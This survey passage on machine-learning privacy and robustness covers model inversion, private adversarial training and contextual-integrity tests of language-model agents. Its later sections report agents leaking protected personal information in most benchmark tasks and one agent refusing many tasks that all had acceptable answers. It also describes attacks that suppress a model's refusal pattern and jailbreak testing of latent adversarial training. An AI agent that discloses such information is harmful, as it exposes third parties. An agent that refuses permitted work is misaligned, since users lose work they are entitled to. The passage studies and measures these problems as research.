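Model inversion depends more on what a network has learned about each class than on how it treats individual records. In the simplest version, the attacker starts with a grey image and uses the gradient to increase the network's score for a chosen class. With an ordinary network, the result is often unrecognisable, as in similar experiments by Salvatore and colleagues. A robust network gives high scores to fewer unrecognisable images near the starting point, so the attacker has to produce an image that resembles the class.

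Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, compared two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with an adversarially trained one. Starting from a grey image, the attack got one of the ordinary networks to classify the image as a bird within 3 steps. It took 1,136 steps on the adversarially trained network of the same design, but the resulting image was much more recognisable. The average L2 distance between the reconstructions and the most similar training images was 82.4 for the adversarially trained network, 97.1 for the ordinary network of the same design and 132.5 for the other ordinary network.

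This evidence is limited because it comes from three networks and the researchers judged most results by eye. They also used each target network's own internal values to find the most similar training image, so the comparison depended partly on the network under attack. A recognisable bird does not necessarily reveal any particular photograph, and Mejia and colleagues acknowledge that better measures are needed to distinguish a copied training image from a general trend. This distinction matters less in face recognition, where each class is one person and a typical image of the class shows that person's face.

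### Privacy from fragile features

*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) studied inversion of face recognition networks. The main attack searches the images a face generator can produce for one that the target network identifies as a chosen person. A separate network then classifies the reconstruction by identity, and the reconstruction rate is the share of reconstructions it matches to the correct person.

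Developers of several recent defences believed that their methods worked by making a network depend less on its training images. Torp and colleagues present three experiments against this view:

1. They measured the statistical dependence between training images and the network's internal values. Effective defences did not consistently reduce it. When they adjusted one defence to reduce it sharply in the early layers, the reconstruction rate rose from 78.0% to 81.5%, though dependence in the deepest measured layer barely changed.
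2. They trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could fit only by memorising. It reached 99.6% training accuracy, but the attack failed.
3. They deleted 97.8% of the pixels in each training image before training. The reconstruction rate was still 59.2%, compared with 63.4% for a network of similar accuracy trained on complete images.

Shuffling leaves no class that corresponds to one person, so the attack in the second experiment had no face to recover. The experiment still shows that a network can memorise its data without being vulnerable to this attack. In the third, the remaining pixels were probably the most informative ones, since the network still reached 91.0% test accuracy. The generator can supply the rest of a plausible face.

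Their alternative explanation is that the defences make networks rely on non-robust features, which help predict the label but can be reversed by tiny perturbations, like the weak features in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. The next table shows the results for one network design on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs. MID, BiDO and TL-DMI are the defences, and the last two columns give accuracy under AutoAttack.

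| Defence | Reconstruction rate | Test accuracy | r = 0.0005 | r = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 95.8% | 89.9% | 12.2% |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 92.8% | 84.7% | 12.1% |
| MID | 39.1% | 95.0% | 77.0% | 0.6% |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 91.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Across 18 networks, a statistical model based on ordinary and robust accuracy explained about 95% of the variation in reconstruction rates, though its five coefficients are a lot for 18 networks. In this model, lowering the reconstruction rate by one percentage point reduces robust accuracy by an estimated 0.31 points at radius r = 0.0025. At r = 0.0005 the estimate is 5.4 points, with a wide uncertainty range of 2.9 to 58.3. Both radii are extremely small, since even 0.0025 is less than one brightness level out of 255. At the usual 8/255, every network scored 0% robust accuracy, including the undefended ones.

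A direct experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Torp and colleagues developed anti-adversarial training (AT-AT), which deliberately teaches a network to use non-robust features. For each training image x with label y, the developer picks a wrong label y′ at random and uses PGD to find a small perturbation δ that makes the network answer y′. The network then learns to give y for the original image and y′ for the altered one, by minimising

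L(θ, x, y) + λ × L(θ, x + δ, y′)

A larger λ gives more weight to the non-robust features, so the developer can choose how much robustness to give up. In an experiment with ten networks, half of them randomly assigned to this method, the method reduced the reconstruction rate from 84% to 6.5%.

### Are robust faces easier to reconstruct?

The first analysis did not cover adversarially trained networks. The same researchers tested them later, and the usual attack reconstructed fewer faces from them than from undefended networks, contrary to both the researchers' own theory and the work of Mejia and colleagues. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) argue that the measurement was at fault. They rescored the same reconstructions with an adversarially trained evaluator.

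| Target network | FaceScrub, usual evaluator | FaceScrub, robust evaluator | CelebA, usual evaluator | CelebA, robust evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% | 45.9% | 51.8% |
| Adversarial training, smaller radius | 67.6% | 93.4% | 41.5% | 71.3% |
| Adversarial training, larger radius | 43.0% | 90.1% | 26.6% | 73.4% |
| Anti-adversarial training | 5.8% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 5.9% |

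Changing the evaluator reverses the ranking of undefended and adversarially trained networks. Smith and colleagues do not treat either evaluator as definitive. The robust evaluator may recognise facial structure that the usual one misses, but it may also favour images made with a network trained in the same way. A third measure, the distance between reconstructions and real photographs according to a separate face recognition network, is inconclusive because on FaceScrub it places the undefended network between the two adversarially trained ones. Human judges could test which evaluator better reflects whether a face is recognisable.

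The usual attack was also too weak. Smith and colleagues changed its loss function and increased its learning rate tenfold. Under the usual evaluator, the FaceScrub reconstruction rate rose from 10.5% to 69.2% for one defence, NegLS, and from 82.3% to 96.9% for the undefended network. With both the stronger attacks and the robust evaluator, the earlier statistical model explained about 74% of the variation among networks not used to fit it.

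Anti-adversarial training withstood the stronger attacks best. Its reconstruction rate on FaceScrub stayed at 5.8%, and its test accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 94.3% for the undefended network. The attacks were strengthened only in general ways, so one designed specifically for this method might do better. Still, the evidence so far that making a network fragile protects the faces in its training data is stronger than the evidence that making it robust exposes them.

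## Training one model to be both private and robust

Developers who want a model to be both private and robust can combine DP-SGD with adversarial training, but the two conflict. Adversarial training makes altered copies of every record, which gives each record more influence on the model, while DP-SGD has to limit that influence.

An adversarial example made from a patient's scan looks almost the same as the scan, so training on it can reveal just as much about the patient. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* warns that such examples can disclose who was in the training data. Suppose a developer adds three altered copies of each scan and runs DP-SGD as if each were a separate record. If the guarantee is ε = 1 for each record, a patient with four records gets a weaker guarantee of ε = 4.

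### One private adversarial update

Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, avoid this problem by clipping all of a record's copies together. In each update, only steps 2 to 4 differ from ordinary DP-SGD:

1. Choose a random batch.
2. Make K altered copies of each record in the batch, either with random noise or with an attack on the current model.
3. Average the loss over the original and its K copies.
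4. Compute the gradient of this average, which gives one gradient per record.
5. Clip that gradient to length C.
6. Add up the clipped gradients, add noise and update the parameters.

One record can change the sum by at most C, however many copies it has, so ε is the same as for ordinary DP-SGD. If the developer instead clipped each copy separately before summing, a record and its three copies could together change the sum by up to 4C. The privacy protection would then be equivalent to using a noise multiplier a quarter as large.

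The attack in step 2 may use the current parameters, because DP-SGD already protects them, but it must not use other records. Some training techniques combine records by blending two images into one, or by rescaling the network's internal values by their average over the batch. Removing one record then changes the gradients of the others. In a batch of 1,000, each of the other 999 clipped gradients could change by up to 2C, so the sum could change by almost 2,000C. Noise designed for a change of C would then give almost no privacy guarantee.

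Adversarial copies of a record use no extra privacy budget, but they require more computation. With three copies, each made with seven steps of PGD, a record needs 25 gradient computations per update instead of one.

The 2020 method StoBatch protects records earlier, by adding Laplace noise to the training images before training starts. It then makes adversarial examples from the noisy images. Computation on a private output cannot weaken its privacy guarantee, so these examples reveal nothing more about the original images. StoBatch also divides the data into fixed, non-overlapping batches, and its developers argue that this keeps the privacy loss from adding up over training steps. At prediction time, noise in the image and in a hidden layer provides a robustness certificate like PixelDP's.

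However, StoBatch's stated ε may be far too small. Adding Laplace noise of scale b to every pixel gives ε = 1/b for an L1 change of 1, and its theorem appears to use this value for the noisy images. But if pixel values range from −1 to 1, replacing a 784-pixel image can produce an L1 change of up to 1,568, which would make this part of ε 1,568 times as large. Unless the proof accounts for this, the guarantee does not cover a whole record.

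### Measured costs

Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022), in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, trained a small network on MNIST in four ways. Private training had ε = 3.8 and δ = 0.00001, and adversarial training used an L-infinity radius of 0.3. The accuracies on unaltered images were:

| | Without privacy | With privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.03% | 96.10% |
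| Adversarial training | 99.20% | 94.43% |

Private training alone lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and adversarial training alone did not lower it, but the two together lowered it by 4.6 points. Adversarial training also improved accuracy under attack slightly less when it was private. The difference was larger on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 and a radius of 8/255. Hayes and colleagues expected this because each CIFAR-10 image consists of more values.

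Hayes and colleagues also derived upper bounds on the training loss of a linear classifier. If every example lies at least a distance γ from the best boundary, an attacker with radius r effectively reduces this margin to γ − r. The bound's main term is proportional to 1/(γ − r)², so an attacker whose radius is half the margin quadruples that term. Privacy adds terms proportional to the number of inputs and the variance of the noise. The only part of the bound that involves both the noise and the radius slightly lowers the bound. The theory therefore does not explain why combining privacy and robustness hurt performance more than the two did separately, and they do not claim their bounds are tight.

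Wu and colleagues trained networks with ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001, then used randomized smoothing to certify the networks' predictions. They trained the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks from scratch and pretrained the CIFAR-10 network on ImageNet. In the table, "Certified" means certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.25, with smoothing noise of 0.25.

| Training | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, certified | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, certified | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, certified |
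|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.14% | 83.6% | 89.28% | 55.5% | 94.79% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 98.13% | 88.3% | 85.87% | 53.2% | 89.74% | 3.3% |
| DP-SGD with noisy copies | 98.13% | 95.7% | 84.76% | 75.8% | 87.61% | 41.8% |
| DP-SGD with adversarial copies | 98.08% | 96.0% | 83.97% | 75.9% | 87.89% | 44.3% |

On CIFAR-10, noisy copies raised certified accuracy from 3.3% to 41.8%, while lowering ordinary accuracy by about two points and leaving privacy unchanged. The networks in the first two rows had never trained on noisy images. Adversarial copies did slightly better than noisy ones here but worse on CIFAR-10 when the smoothing noise was heavier. Making more copies hardly helped, so Wu and colleagues recommend a small number of noisy copies, which take much less computation.

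The table does not include a network trained on noisy copies without privacy, so it does not show how much privacy worsens a robust model's performance. Wu and colleagues also report much higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than StoBatch and two other earlier methods. But they took the figures for those methods from a 2022 paper by Tang and colleagues, who had used different networks, so the training method may not account for the whole improvement.

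Bu and Zhang did compare robust training with and without privacy, using their pretrained CIFAR-10 network and an L-infinity training radius of 2/255. The table shows accuracy under PGD:

| Adversarial training | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without privacy | 93.42% | 89.07% | 83.07% | 66.99% |
| ε = 8 | 91.70% | 86.12% | 78.62% | 57.84% |
| ε = 2 | 90.46% | 83.83% | 75.56% | 53.61% |

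Privacy at ε = 2 lowered accuracy by 3 points without an attack and by 13 points under an attack at 8/255. The drop was much smaller for L2 attacks. At an L2 radius of 0.5, the adversarially trained model scored 71.22% without privacy and 70.54% with ε = 2. A private model tuned for robustness, but without adversarial training, scored higher than both at 71.99%.

Bu and Zhang report 82.69% accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.25 with ε = 2, almost twice the best certified accuracy that Wu and colleagues report at that radius with ε = 3. However, they used different networks, and only Wu and colleagues' figure is backed by a proof.

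### A proven lower bound

*Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proved that no method can remove these drawbacks for some tasks, though better methods might for others. A halfspace is a linear classifier without the constant b. The proof assumes that every input has an L2 length of at most 1 and that some halfspace withstands every L2 change of up to γ. The learner must find a classifier that withstands changes of up to 0.9γ on most inputs. The table shows how the number of training examples needed grows, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, when ε is fixed and each input has d ≥ 1/γ² dimensions.

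| Privacy | Accurate on unaltered inputs | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/γ² | 1/γ² |
| δ = 0 | 1/γ² | d |
| Small positive δ | 1/γ² | √d/γ |

The number of examples needed depends on d only when the model must be both private and robust. With γ = 0.1, the three formulas give 100, 784 and 280 for a 784-pixel image. For a colour photograph of 150,528 values, they give 100, 150,528 and about 3,900.

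With δ = 0, the proof runs as follows:

1. Choose K directions that are almost perpendicular to each other. The largest possible K grows exponentially with d.
2. Give each direction its own task with two inputs: a point at distance 1.01γ along the direction, with label +1, and the opposite point, with label −1.
3. Take the positive point of one task and the negative point of another. They are only about 1.43γ apart, so the balls of radius 0.9γ around them overlap. No classifier can be robust on both tasks, because it would have to give the overlap two labels.
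4. One can turn any dataset of n records into any other with at most 2n additions and removals. If the learner succeeds at least half the time on every task, group privacy means that on any one dataset it must return a classifier suited to each task with probability at least ½e^(−2nε).
5. No classifier suits two tasks, so these K probabilities add up to at most 1. Therefore n is at least ln(K/2)/(2ε), which grows in proportion to d.

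Step 3 fails without the robustness requirement, because a random halfspace labels both points of a task correctly half the time, so one classifier can work for many tasks.

The theorem shows that training a model to be both private and robust requires more data. Ghazi and colleagues also give private, robust algorithms that need about as many examples as the table states. One of these algorithms adds up the examples that lie too close to the boundary, or on the wrong side of it, and moves the weights by this sum plus Gaussian noise. In MNIST experiments with ε = 0.5, it was about as accurate as a DP-SGD network on unaltered images, and its accuracy fell much more slowly as the L2 radius grew. The comparison favours the network, because the network was tested with an attack, which can overstate robustness.

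The proof for a positive δ applies only if the learner must return a halfspace. For other classifiers, the proven minimum is still 1/γ², so a better method might exist. Ghazi and colleagues left the question open for L-infinity attacks and neural networks, so the tradeoffs measured for neural networks could be partly avoidable.

### Must a model memorise rare examples?

Another argument that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable comes from Vitaly Feldman, who wrote in 2020 that a model may have to memorise rare examples to be as accurate as possible. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans, and 20% of all patients belong to subgroups so small that each contains only one patient in 10,000. About 37% of these subgroups will appear exactly once in the data, and those subgroups account for about 7.4% of future patients. If nothing else in the data resembles them, the model can learn the right diagnosis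 for each one only from its single scan.

Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from one patient's scan. Suppose the training data includes only one scan from a particular subgroup of patients, and there are ten possible diagnoses. A model trained without that scan would be right about a new patient from the subgroup about 10% of the time. At ε = 1, adding the scan can raise this to at most 27.2%. Robustness makes the task harder, because the model must also be right about every altered version of the new patient's scan. Robust learning may also need more data for common cases, as Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018.

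There are several replies:

- **More data.** With 100,000 scans, each of these subgroups appears about ten times. At ε = 1, ten records raise the limit from 27.2% to over 99.99%, though at ε = 0.1 they raise it only to 27.2%. But if there are still rarer subgroups, a larger dataset will contain new cases that appear only once.
- **Pretraining.** A network pretrained on public images needs to learn less from each private record. The small L2 costs in Bu and Zhang's experiments support this, but public images may not include the hospital's rare cases.
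- **Distributions without a long tail.** If every kind of case is common, the model has no need to memorise single records. Many benchmarks may be closer to this than medical data.

The last reply does not affect the theorem of Ghazi and colleagues. Each of their tasks has only two possible inputs, both common, so the need for extra data does not come from rare examples.

### Unequal costs for rare groups

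Private training can reduce accuracy much more for some groups than for others, even when average accuracy is high. This effect is called disparate impact, and *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) identifies uneven clipping as its main cause. Suppose a batch contains 90 common records with gradients of length 0.5 and 10 rare records that the model still gets wrong, with gradients of length 5. If the gradients within each group point the same way, they add up to 45 for the common group and 50 for the rare group. A clip norm of 1 leaves the common total at 45 but cuts the rare total to 10, so the rare group's share of the combined length falls from 53% to 18%.

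Noise adds to the problem. Xu and Chen's upper bound on a group's loss contains a privacy term inversely proportional to the group's share of the training data, so the term is nine times as large for a group with 5% of the data as for an otherwise similar group with 45%. Their lower bound on the expected loss also has a privacy term that grows as the share shrinks. This supports the claim that small groups do worse, although the ranges between the bounds could overlap for two groups.

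Rare cases may also be easier to attack. Wu and colleagues found that after training with DP-SGD, the gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels were very large for some MNIST test images, which can make adversarial examples easier to find. They think this is probably because clipping keeps the network from learning unusual examples. According to Cresswell, adversarial training also widens differences in accuracy between classes. The two effects might add up, but the main results of Hayes, Wu, Bu and their colleagues are averages over all test images, so they don't show whether this happens.

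Cresswell cites evidence that correcting the inequality by giving an underrepresented group more weight in training can make the group's records easier to identify by membership inference and easier to turn into adversarial examples. Cresswell concludes that researchers should measure privacy, robustness, fairness and similar properties together whenever they try to improve one of them, and recommends shared benchmarks for doing so. Developers should also decide before training which properties matter most in their application.

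This advice is sensible even if such conflicts are less common than Cresswell believes. The paper sets out to collect negative interactions, so it cannot show how often they occur or how large they usually are. It also describes a rise from 19% to 95% in the experiments of Boenisch and colleagues as an increase in successful membership inference, but those figures match the success rates of their boundary attack, which alters test images and does not infer membership.

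### What developers should report

For a model that is supposed to be both private and robust, developers should state:

- **The norm and radius.** The measured cost of privacy can depend heavily on both.
- **The attack or certificate** behind each robust accuracy.
- **ε and δ.** Developers should also explain how they accounted for altered copies of a record and for trial runs on the private data.
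- **The unit of privacy.** Developers should also name any pretraining data that the guarantee does not cover.
- **Accuracy by group, with and without an attack.** If 5% of patients belong to a rare group and every attack on their scans succeeds, the model's average robust accuracy can still be 95%.

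## Stating acceptable behaviour when no norm fits

Before giving formal definitions, Papernot stated in plain language what a security policy and a privacy policy should require. A secure system should model exactly the task it was designed for. It should have no implementation errors, predict correctly on every valid input, and have no additional behaviour, such as responding to a backdoor. A private system's behaviour should not reflect any private information. He formalised the privacy policy as differential privacy, but had only the Lp norm for the security policy. Papernot (2020) added in *What Does It Mean for Machine Learning to Be Trustworthy?* that designing secure systems requires a solid understanding of legitimate behaviour. According to Wright's *Research summary* (2020), Papernot concluded that research is needed to align machine learning with human norms.

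### Does the privacy definition fit better?

Differential privacy has the clear advantage of requiring no judgement about meaning, since anyone can determine whether two datasets differ by one record. Robustness depends on whether two inputs deserve the same label, and an Lp ball only roughly approximates human judgement on that question.

The advantage disappears when a secret is spread over several people's messages, as with Alice's divorce, because someone then has to judge which messages reveal it. Papernot's informal policy is broader, since it covers private information no matter how many records contain it.

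Another gap appears when a patient asks a hospital to delete her data after the hospital has trained a model on it. Wright reports that Papernot's group did not consider differentially private training sufficient, because her record would still have influenced the model's parameters. The group explored a method that divides the data into separate parts, trains on each part, and saves the intermediate results, so that developers need to retrain only on the part that contained her record.

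### Distances between sentences

Distance is an even poorer guide to meaning in text than in images. Suppose a system checks medical advice, and an attacker may alter the sentence "These tablets are safe for children". One measure of the change is edit distance, here the number of words one must replace, insert or delete. Another is the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or sentences inside a model.

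A simple embedding could score each word on how closely it relates to medicines, children and safety, then average each score over the sentence. In this example, "tablets" and "medicine" score 1 for medicines, "children" and "kids" score 1 for children, "safe" scores 1 for safety, and "unsafe" and "risk" score 0.9 for safety. All other scores are 0. These numbers are invented, but learned embeddings can also place opposites close together, because opposites often appear in similar sentences.

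| Altered sentence | Edit distance | Embedding distance (L2) | Same meaning to a reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| These tablets are unsafe for children | 1 | 0.017 | No |
| Kids can take this medicine without risk | 7 | 0.051 | Yes |

By both measures, the sentence with the opposite meaning is closer to the original than the paraphrase is, so any radius that includes the paraphrase also includes the sentence with the opposite meaning.

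A better embedding could separate "safe" from "unsafe". But averaging word embeddings would still give a distance of 0 between "safe for adults but not for children" and "safe for children but not for adults", because they contain the same words. Modern language models can distinguish the two because they take word order into account. But a developer who measures distance with such a model is relying on how the model represents meaning, which can also be wrong.

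The task also determines whether two sentences count as the same. A spam filter should treat all three sentences about tablets alike, but a system that checks medical advice should not.

### Norms inside a language model

An attacker cannot use gradients to change a word slightly, because no word lies partway between "safe" and "unsafe". But a language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes further lists, called activations, in each layer. Developers can perturb these numbers during training just as they perturb pixels.

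*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) perturbs activations within an L2 ball. Let f be the part of the model before the perturbation and g the part after it. The training data pair each harmful request x with a harmless answer y and a harmful one ỹ. The method works as follows:

1. Use PGD to find a perturbation δ, with L2 length at most r, that makes the harmful answer ỹ more likely.
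2. Update the parameters to reduce L(g(f(x) + δ), y), so that the model gives the harmless answer despite the perturbation.
3. Train on ordinary requests as well, to keep the model useful.

A radius in embedding space is hard to interpret. People can look at an image altered by 8/255 and say whether it still shows a cat, but a perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no word, so nobody can check whether it still represents the same request. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) fixes the radius for embeddings at 0.05 and tests the trained models with six kinds of jailbreak (attempts to get a model to answer requests it should refuse). Such tests are necessary because replacing a single word can move its embedding much further than r, so robustness within the ball does not guarantee robustness to rewording.

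*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a different kind of ball, which contains ways to weight the training examples. Suppose four requests have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. With equal weights, the average loss is 2. If the ball allows a weight of 40% on the hardest request and 20% on each of the others, the worst-case average is 2.6, and training concentrates on the hardest request. The paper reports substantially fewer successful attacks than with earlier methods, with similar computation and a similar loss of usefulness. But changing the weights cannot add kinds of request that are missing from the training data. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes an approach by Hu and colleagues that also samples new harmful requests.

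The protection can also depend on which model the attack was derived from. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and Lyons, 2025) studied attacks that suppress the internal pattern associated with refusing. After latent adversarial training, a Llama 2 model resisted these attacks better when the pattern came from another model, but was more vulnerable when it came from the model itself. Two directions accounted for about 75% of the variation in how the trained model's activations differed between harmful and harmless requests, a much higher share than in the comparison models.

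A model that refuses everything is like the classifier that answers "healthy" to every photograph. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* notes that a model that always begins with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests, which do not show whether it would correct itself after starting a harmful answer. Developers also need to know how often a model refuses harmless requests. The 2026 study with the radius of 0.05 measures usefulness by how often a judge model rates the trained model's answers above those of an older OpenAI model. This checks for wrongful refusals only indirectly. A model that refused to explain how to "kill" a frozen program would lose few comparisons if few test questions sounded dangerous.

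### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

Developers can let a classifier abstain when an input is unlike its training data, rather than specify which changes are harmless. Papernot calls this admission control, and his main example is Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which he and Patrick McDaniel introduced in 2018. At each layer of the network, the method finds the training examples whose internal values are closest to those of the new input. It then counts the neighbours, across all layers, whose label differs from the proposed one.

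Suppose it finds ten neighbours in each of three layers, and 10, 8 and 5 of them are labelled "healthy". The count against "healthy" is 0 + 2 + 5 = 7, and the count against "disease" is 23. The developer has computed the same count for 1,000 other scans, using their correct labels. If 30 of them have a count of 7 or more, the answer "healthy" has a credibility of 3%. A hospital that requires at least 5% would send the scan to a doctor.

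If new scans come from the same population as the 1,000, this threshold guarantees that the classifier abstains on at most about 5% of them. The guarantee does not cover an attacker's inputs, because they do not come from that population. Papernot acknowledges in his slides that rejecting outliers is hard when the distribution is unknown. The 5% is also an average, so the classifier could abstain on every scan from a small group of patients.

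The method still needs a distance to find the nearest neighbours, so an attacker can look for an input whose internal values are close to those of the wrong class. Wright describes a 2019 attempt to improve the method by training the network to mix examples of different classes in its layers. Mixing them gave better estimates of uncertainty than keeping the classes far apart, because an unusual input then has more informative neighbours.

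The people who labelled the training data decide what counts as correct, and the developer decides how much uncertainty is acceptable. If the labellers disagreed about similar scans, the neighbours have mixed labels and the classifier is more likely to abstain. Abstaining is a sensible way to handle disagreement when a doctor can take over.

### Written rules

Developers of language models also publish rules in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. The company decides the rules, and people or other models judge whether an answer follows them. A rule against helping with a crime applies however someone words the request, which no perturbation radius could achieve. But judges can interpret a word such as "harmful" differently. No one can prove that a model will follow the rules on every request, so developers can only estimate the rate of violations from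 a sample.

More specific rules leave less room for disagreement. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of agents, which are language models that use software tools to act for a user. Each situation in the test has its own "contract", which lists the people involved, the information the agent may share, and the information it must protect and from whom. In one example, a recruiting coordinator asks an agent to email a manager about job applicants. The agent may report each applicant's progress and experience, but not a background-check note about one applicant's criminal record.

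A language model drafted the contracts, choosing protected items from a fixed list of 39 types. It then judged each item in three roles: someone very protective of privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. Items stayed in only if all three roles agreed. A further check compared each contract with the text of a privacy law or policy. Because disputed items were removed, the test leaves out many of the situations in which guidance would be most useful. Agreement between roles played by one model is also weak evidence about what people think. The researchers therefore had a human annotator check contracts for 50 tasks, and the annotator agreed with 94.3% of the protected items.

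Paraphrasing also causes a problem for the contracts. After checking a contract, Guo and colleagues reworded the request to make unnecessary disclosure more tempting, but kept the list of protected items. In the recruiting example, the reworded request asks for the source's wording on anything "that affects where someone stands". The background check was still awaiting a decision, so a careful assistant might reasonably think it was relevant. A separate check excluded requests that explicitly asked for protected information, but this request comes close to doing so.

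Software outside the model can enforce some rules with certainty. If it removes the background-check note before the model reads the file, the model cannot copy the note into the email, however someone words the request. By contrast, *Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes that a model trained to reason about appropriate disclosure still makes the decision itself. But someone must still tell the software which documents to remove for which recipients, which requires a norm.

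### Do language models respect norms of disclosure?

Even a language model trained with perfect differential privacy could reveal a secret that it reads in a user's email. Researchers have therefore tested whether models preserve contextual integrity when they pass information on.

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tests language models at four levels. At the first level, the model is asked how sensitive a type of information is, and at the second, whether a particular use of it would meet people's expectations. The third level uses a story in which one person could reveal another's secret to a third person. At the fourth, the model must summarise a meeting that began with a secret about someone who joined later. Five people rated each item on the first three levels.

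GPT-4's ratings correlated strongly with people's on the first level (0.86) but hardly at all on the third (0.10). The low figure exaggerates the disagreement. Most raters favoured disclosure in only 9 of the 270 stories, and when human answers vary so little, even a model that usually agrees with them can have a low correlation. GPT-4 revealed the secret at least once in ten attempts in 22% of the stories, and ChatGPT in 93%. In the meeting summaries, GPT-4 revealed the secret 39% of the time and left out information that everyone needed 10% of the time, despite instructions to protect privacy. Asking it to reason step by step raised these figures to 40% and 21%.

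Recognising a norm may be easier for models than acting on it. Mireshghallah and colleagues read ChatGPT's reasoning in stories where it revealed the secret, and found that in 51.2% of these failures it had first acknowledged that privacy mattered. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) reports a similar gap in a small Llama model. A simple classifier could identify the correct norm from the model's activations, but the model disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 scenarios.

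### Sharing enough but not too much

A model can avoid all leaks by sharing nothing, so later tests also measure whether it passes on what the recipient needs. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 125 simulated office tasks, each with four essential and four sensitive pieces of information. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed something sensitive in the fewest tasks, 15.8%, but passed on only 53.1% of the essential information. Grok-3 passed on 95.0% but disclosed something sensitive in 50.9% of tasks. GPT-4.1 passed on nearly as much, 94.6%, and disclosed something sensitive in 25.9% of tasks, so a model can share most of the essential information without leaking as often as Grok-3 did.

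In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents 117 everyday tasks, such as sending a colleague the office items from a shopping list that also included personal ones. On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% and included the required information in 81.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 98.3% and included the required information in 96.6%. Another agent leaked in only 18.8% of tasks, but it refused 41.9% even though every task had an acceptable answer. It leaked in 32.4% of the tasks it attempted.

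To score the answers, Goel and Gurevych combined a program that looks for matching text with a language model that recognises paraphrases. The two agreed on 97.7% of the decisions about leaks but only 84.8% of those about required information, because the program missed paraphrases.

In October 2026, Guo and colleagues tested agents that did not see the contracts and had to infer what was appropriate. The table shows some of the results for 936 tasks. A framework is the software that connects a model to its tools.

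| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Leaked in the first run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

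The same model leaked 8 to 11 percentage points more often in one framework than in another, so testing the model alone is not enough. The leaks also tended to recur on the same tasks. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in five runs on 46% of tasks. If each run had an independent 32.5% chance of leaking, that figure would have been about 86%.

These rates do not show how often agents leak in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. Goel and Gurevych also searched for tasks that produced leaks, and they recommend using their results to compare agents rather than to estimate real rates.

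### Can training fix the problem?

Several methods reduce inappropriate disclosure. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on only about 700 artificial examples, and the models also improved on an established test with human labels. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) has an agent consider who will receive information, and what they could infer from it, before it acts. This reduced privacy failures by 53% to 80% but made the agent somewhat less useful. Goel and Gurevych tried three simple remedies that reduced leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points and also made the agents more useful.

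Memory makes the task harder, because the same fact can be necessary in one conversation and inappropriate in another. *CIMemories*, a test with more than 100 facts per invented user, found that leading models disclosed up to 69% of facts inappropriately. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model leaked about 26% of the facts at least once over 48 tasks from this test. An earlier reinforcement learning method reduced this to 21%, and the paper's own method reduced it to less than 5%.

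Such improvements may not last. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that further training for an innocent purpose, such as making a model more helpful, can weaken its ability to tell appropriate from inappropriate disclosure. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents became more likely to share sensitive information after agents around them had done so. A good test result therefore applies only to the model version and setting tested.

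### Who sets the norm?

All these results depend on who decided which disclosures were wrong. Mireshghallah and colleagues used the opinions of online workers and wrote that they did not intend to be "the arbiter of privacy". *PrivaCI-Bench* (2025) draws on real legal cases, in which a court has already settled the disagreement. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (2026) had several language models check norms that another model had written. The checking models agreed at least 96% of the time, but models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes.

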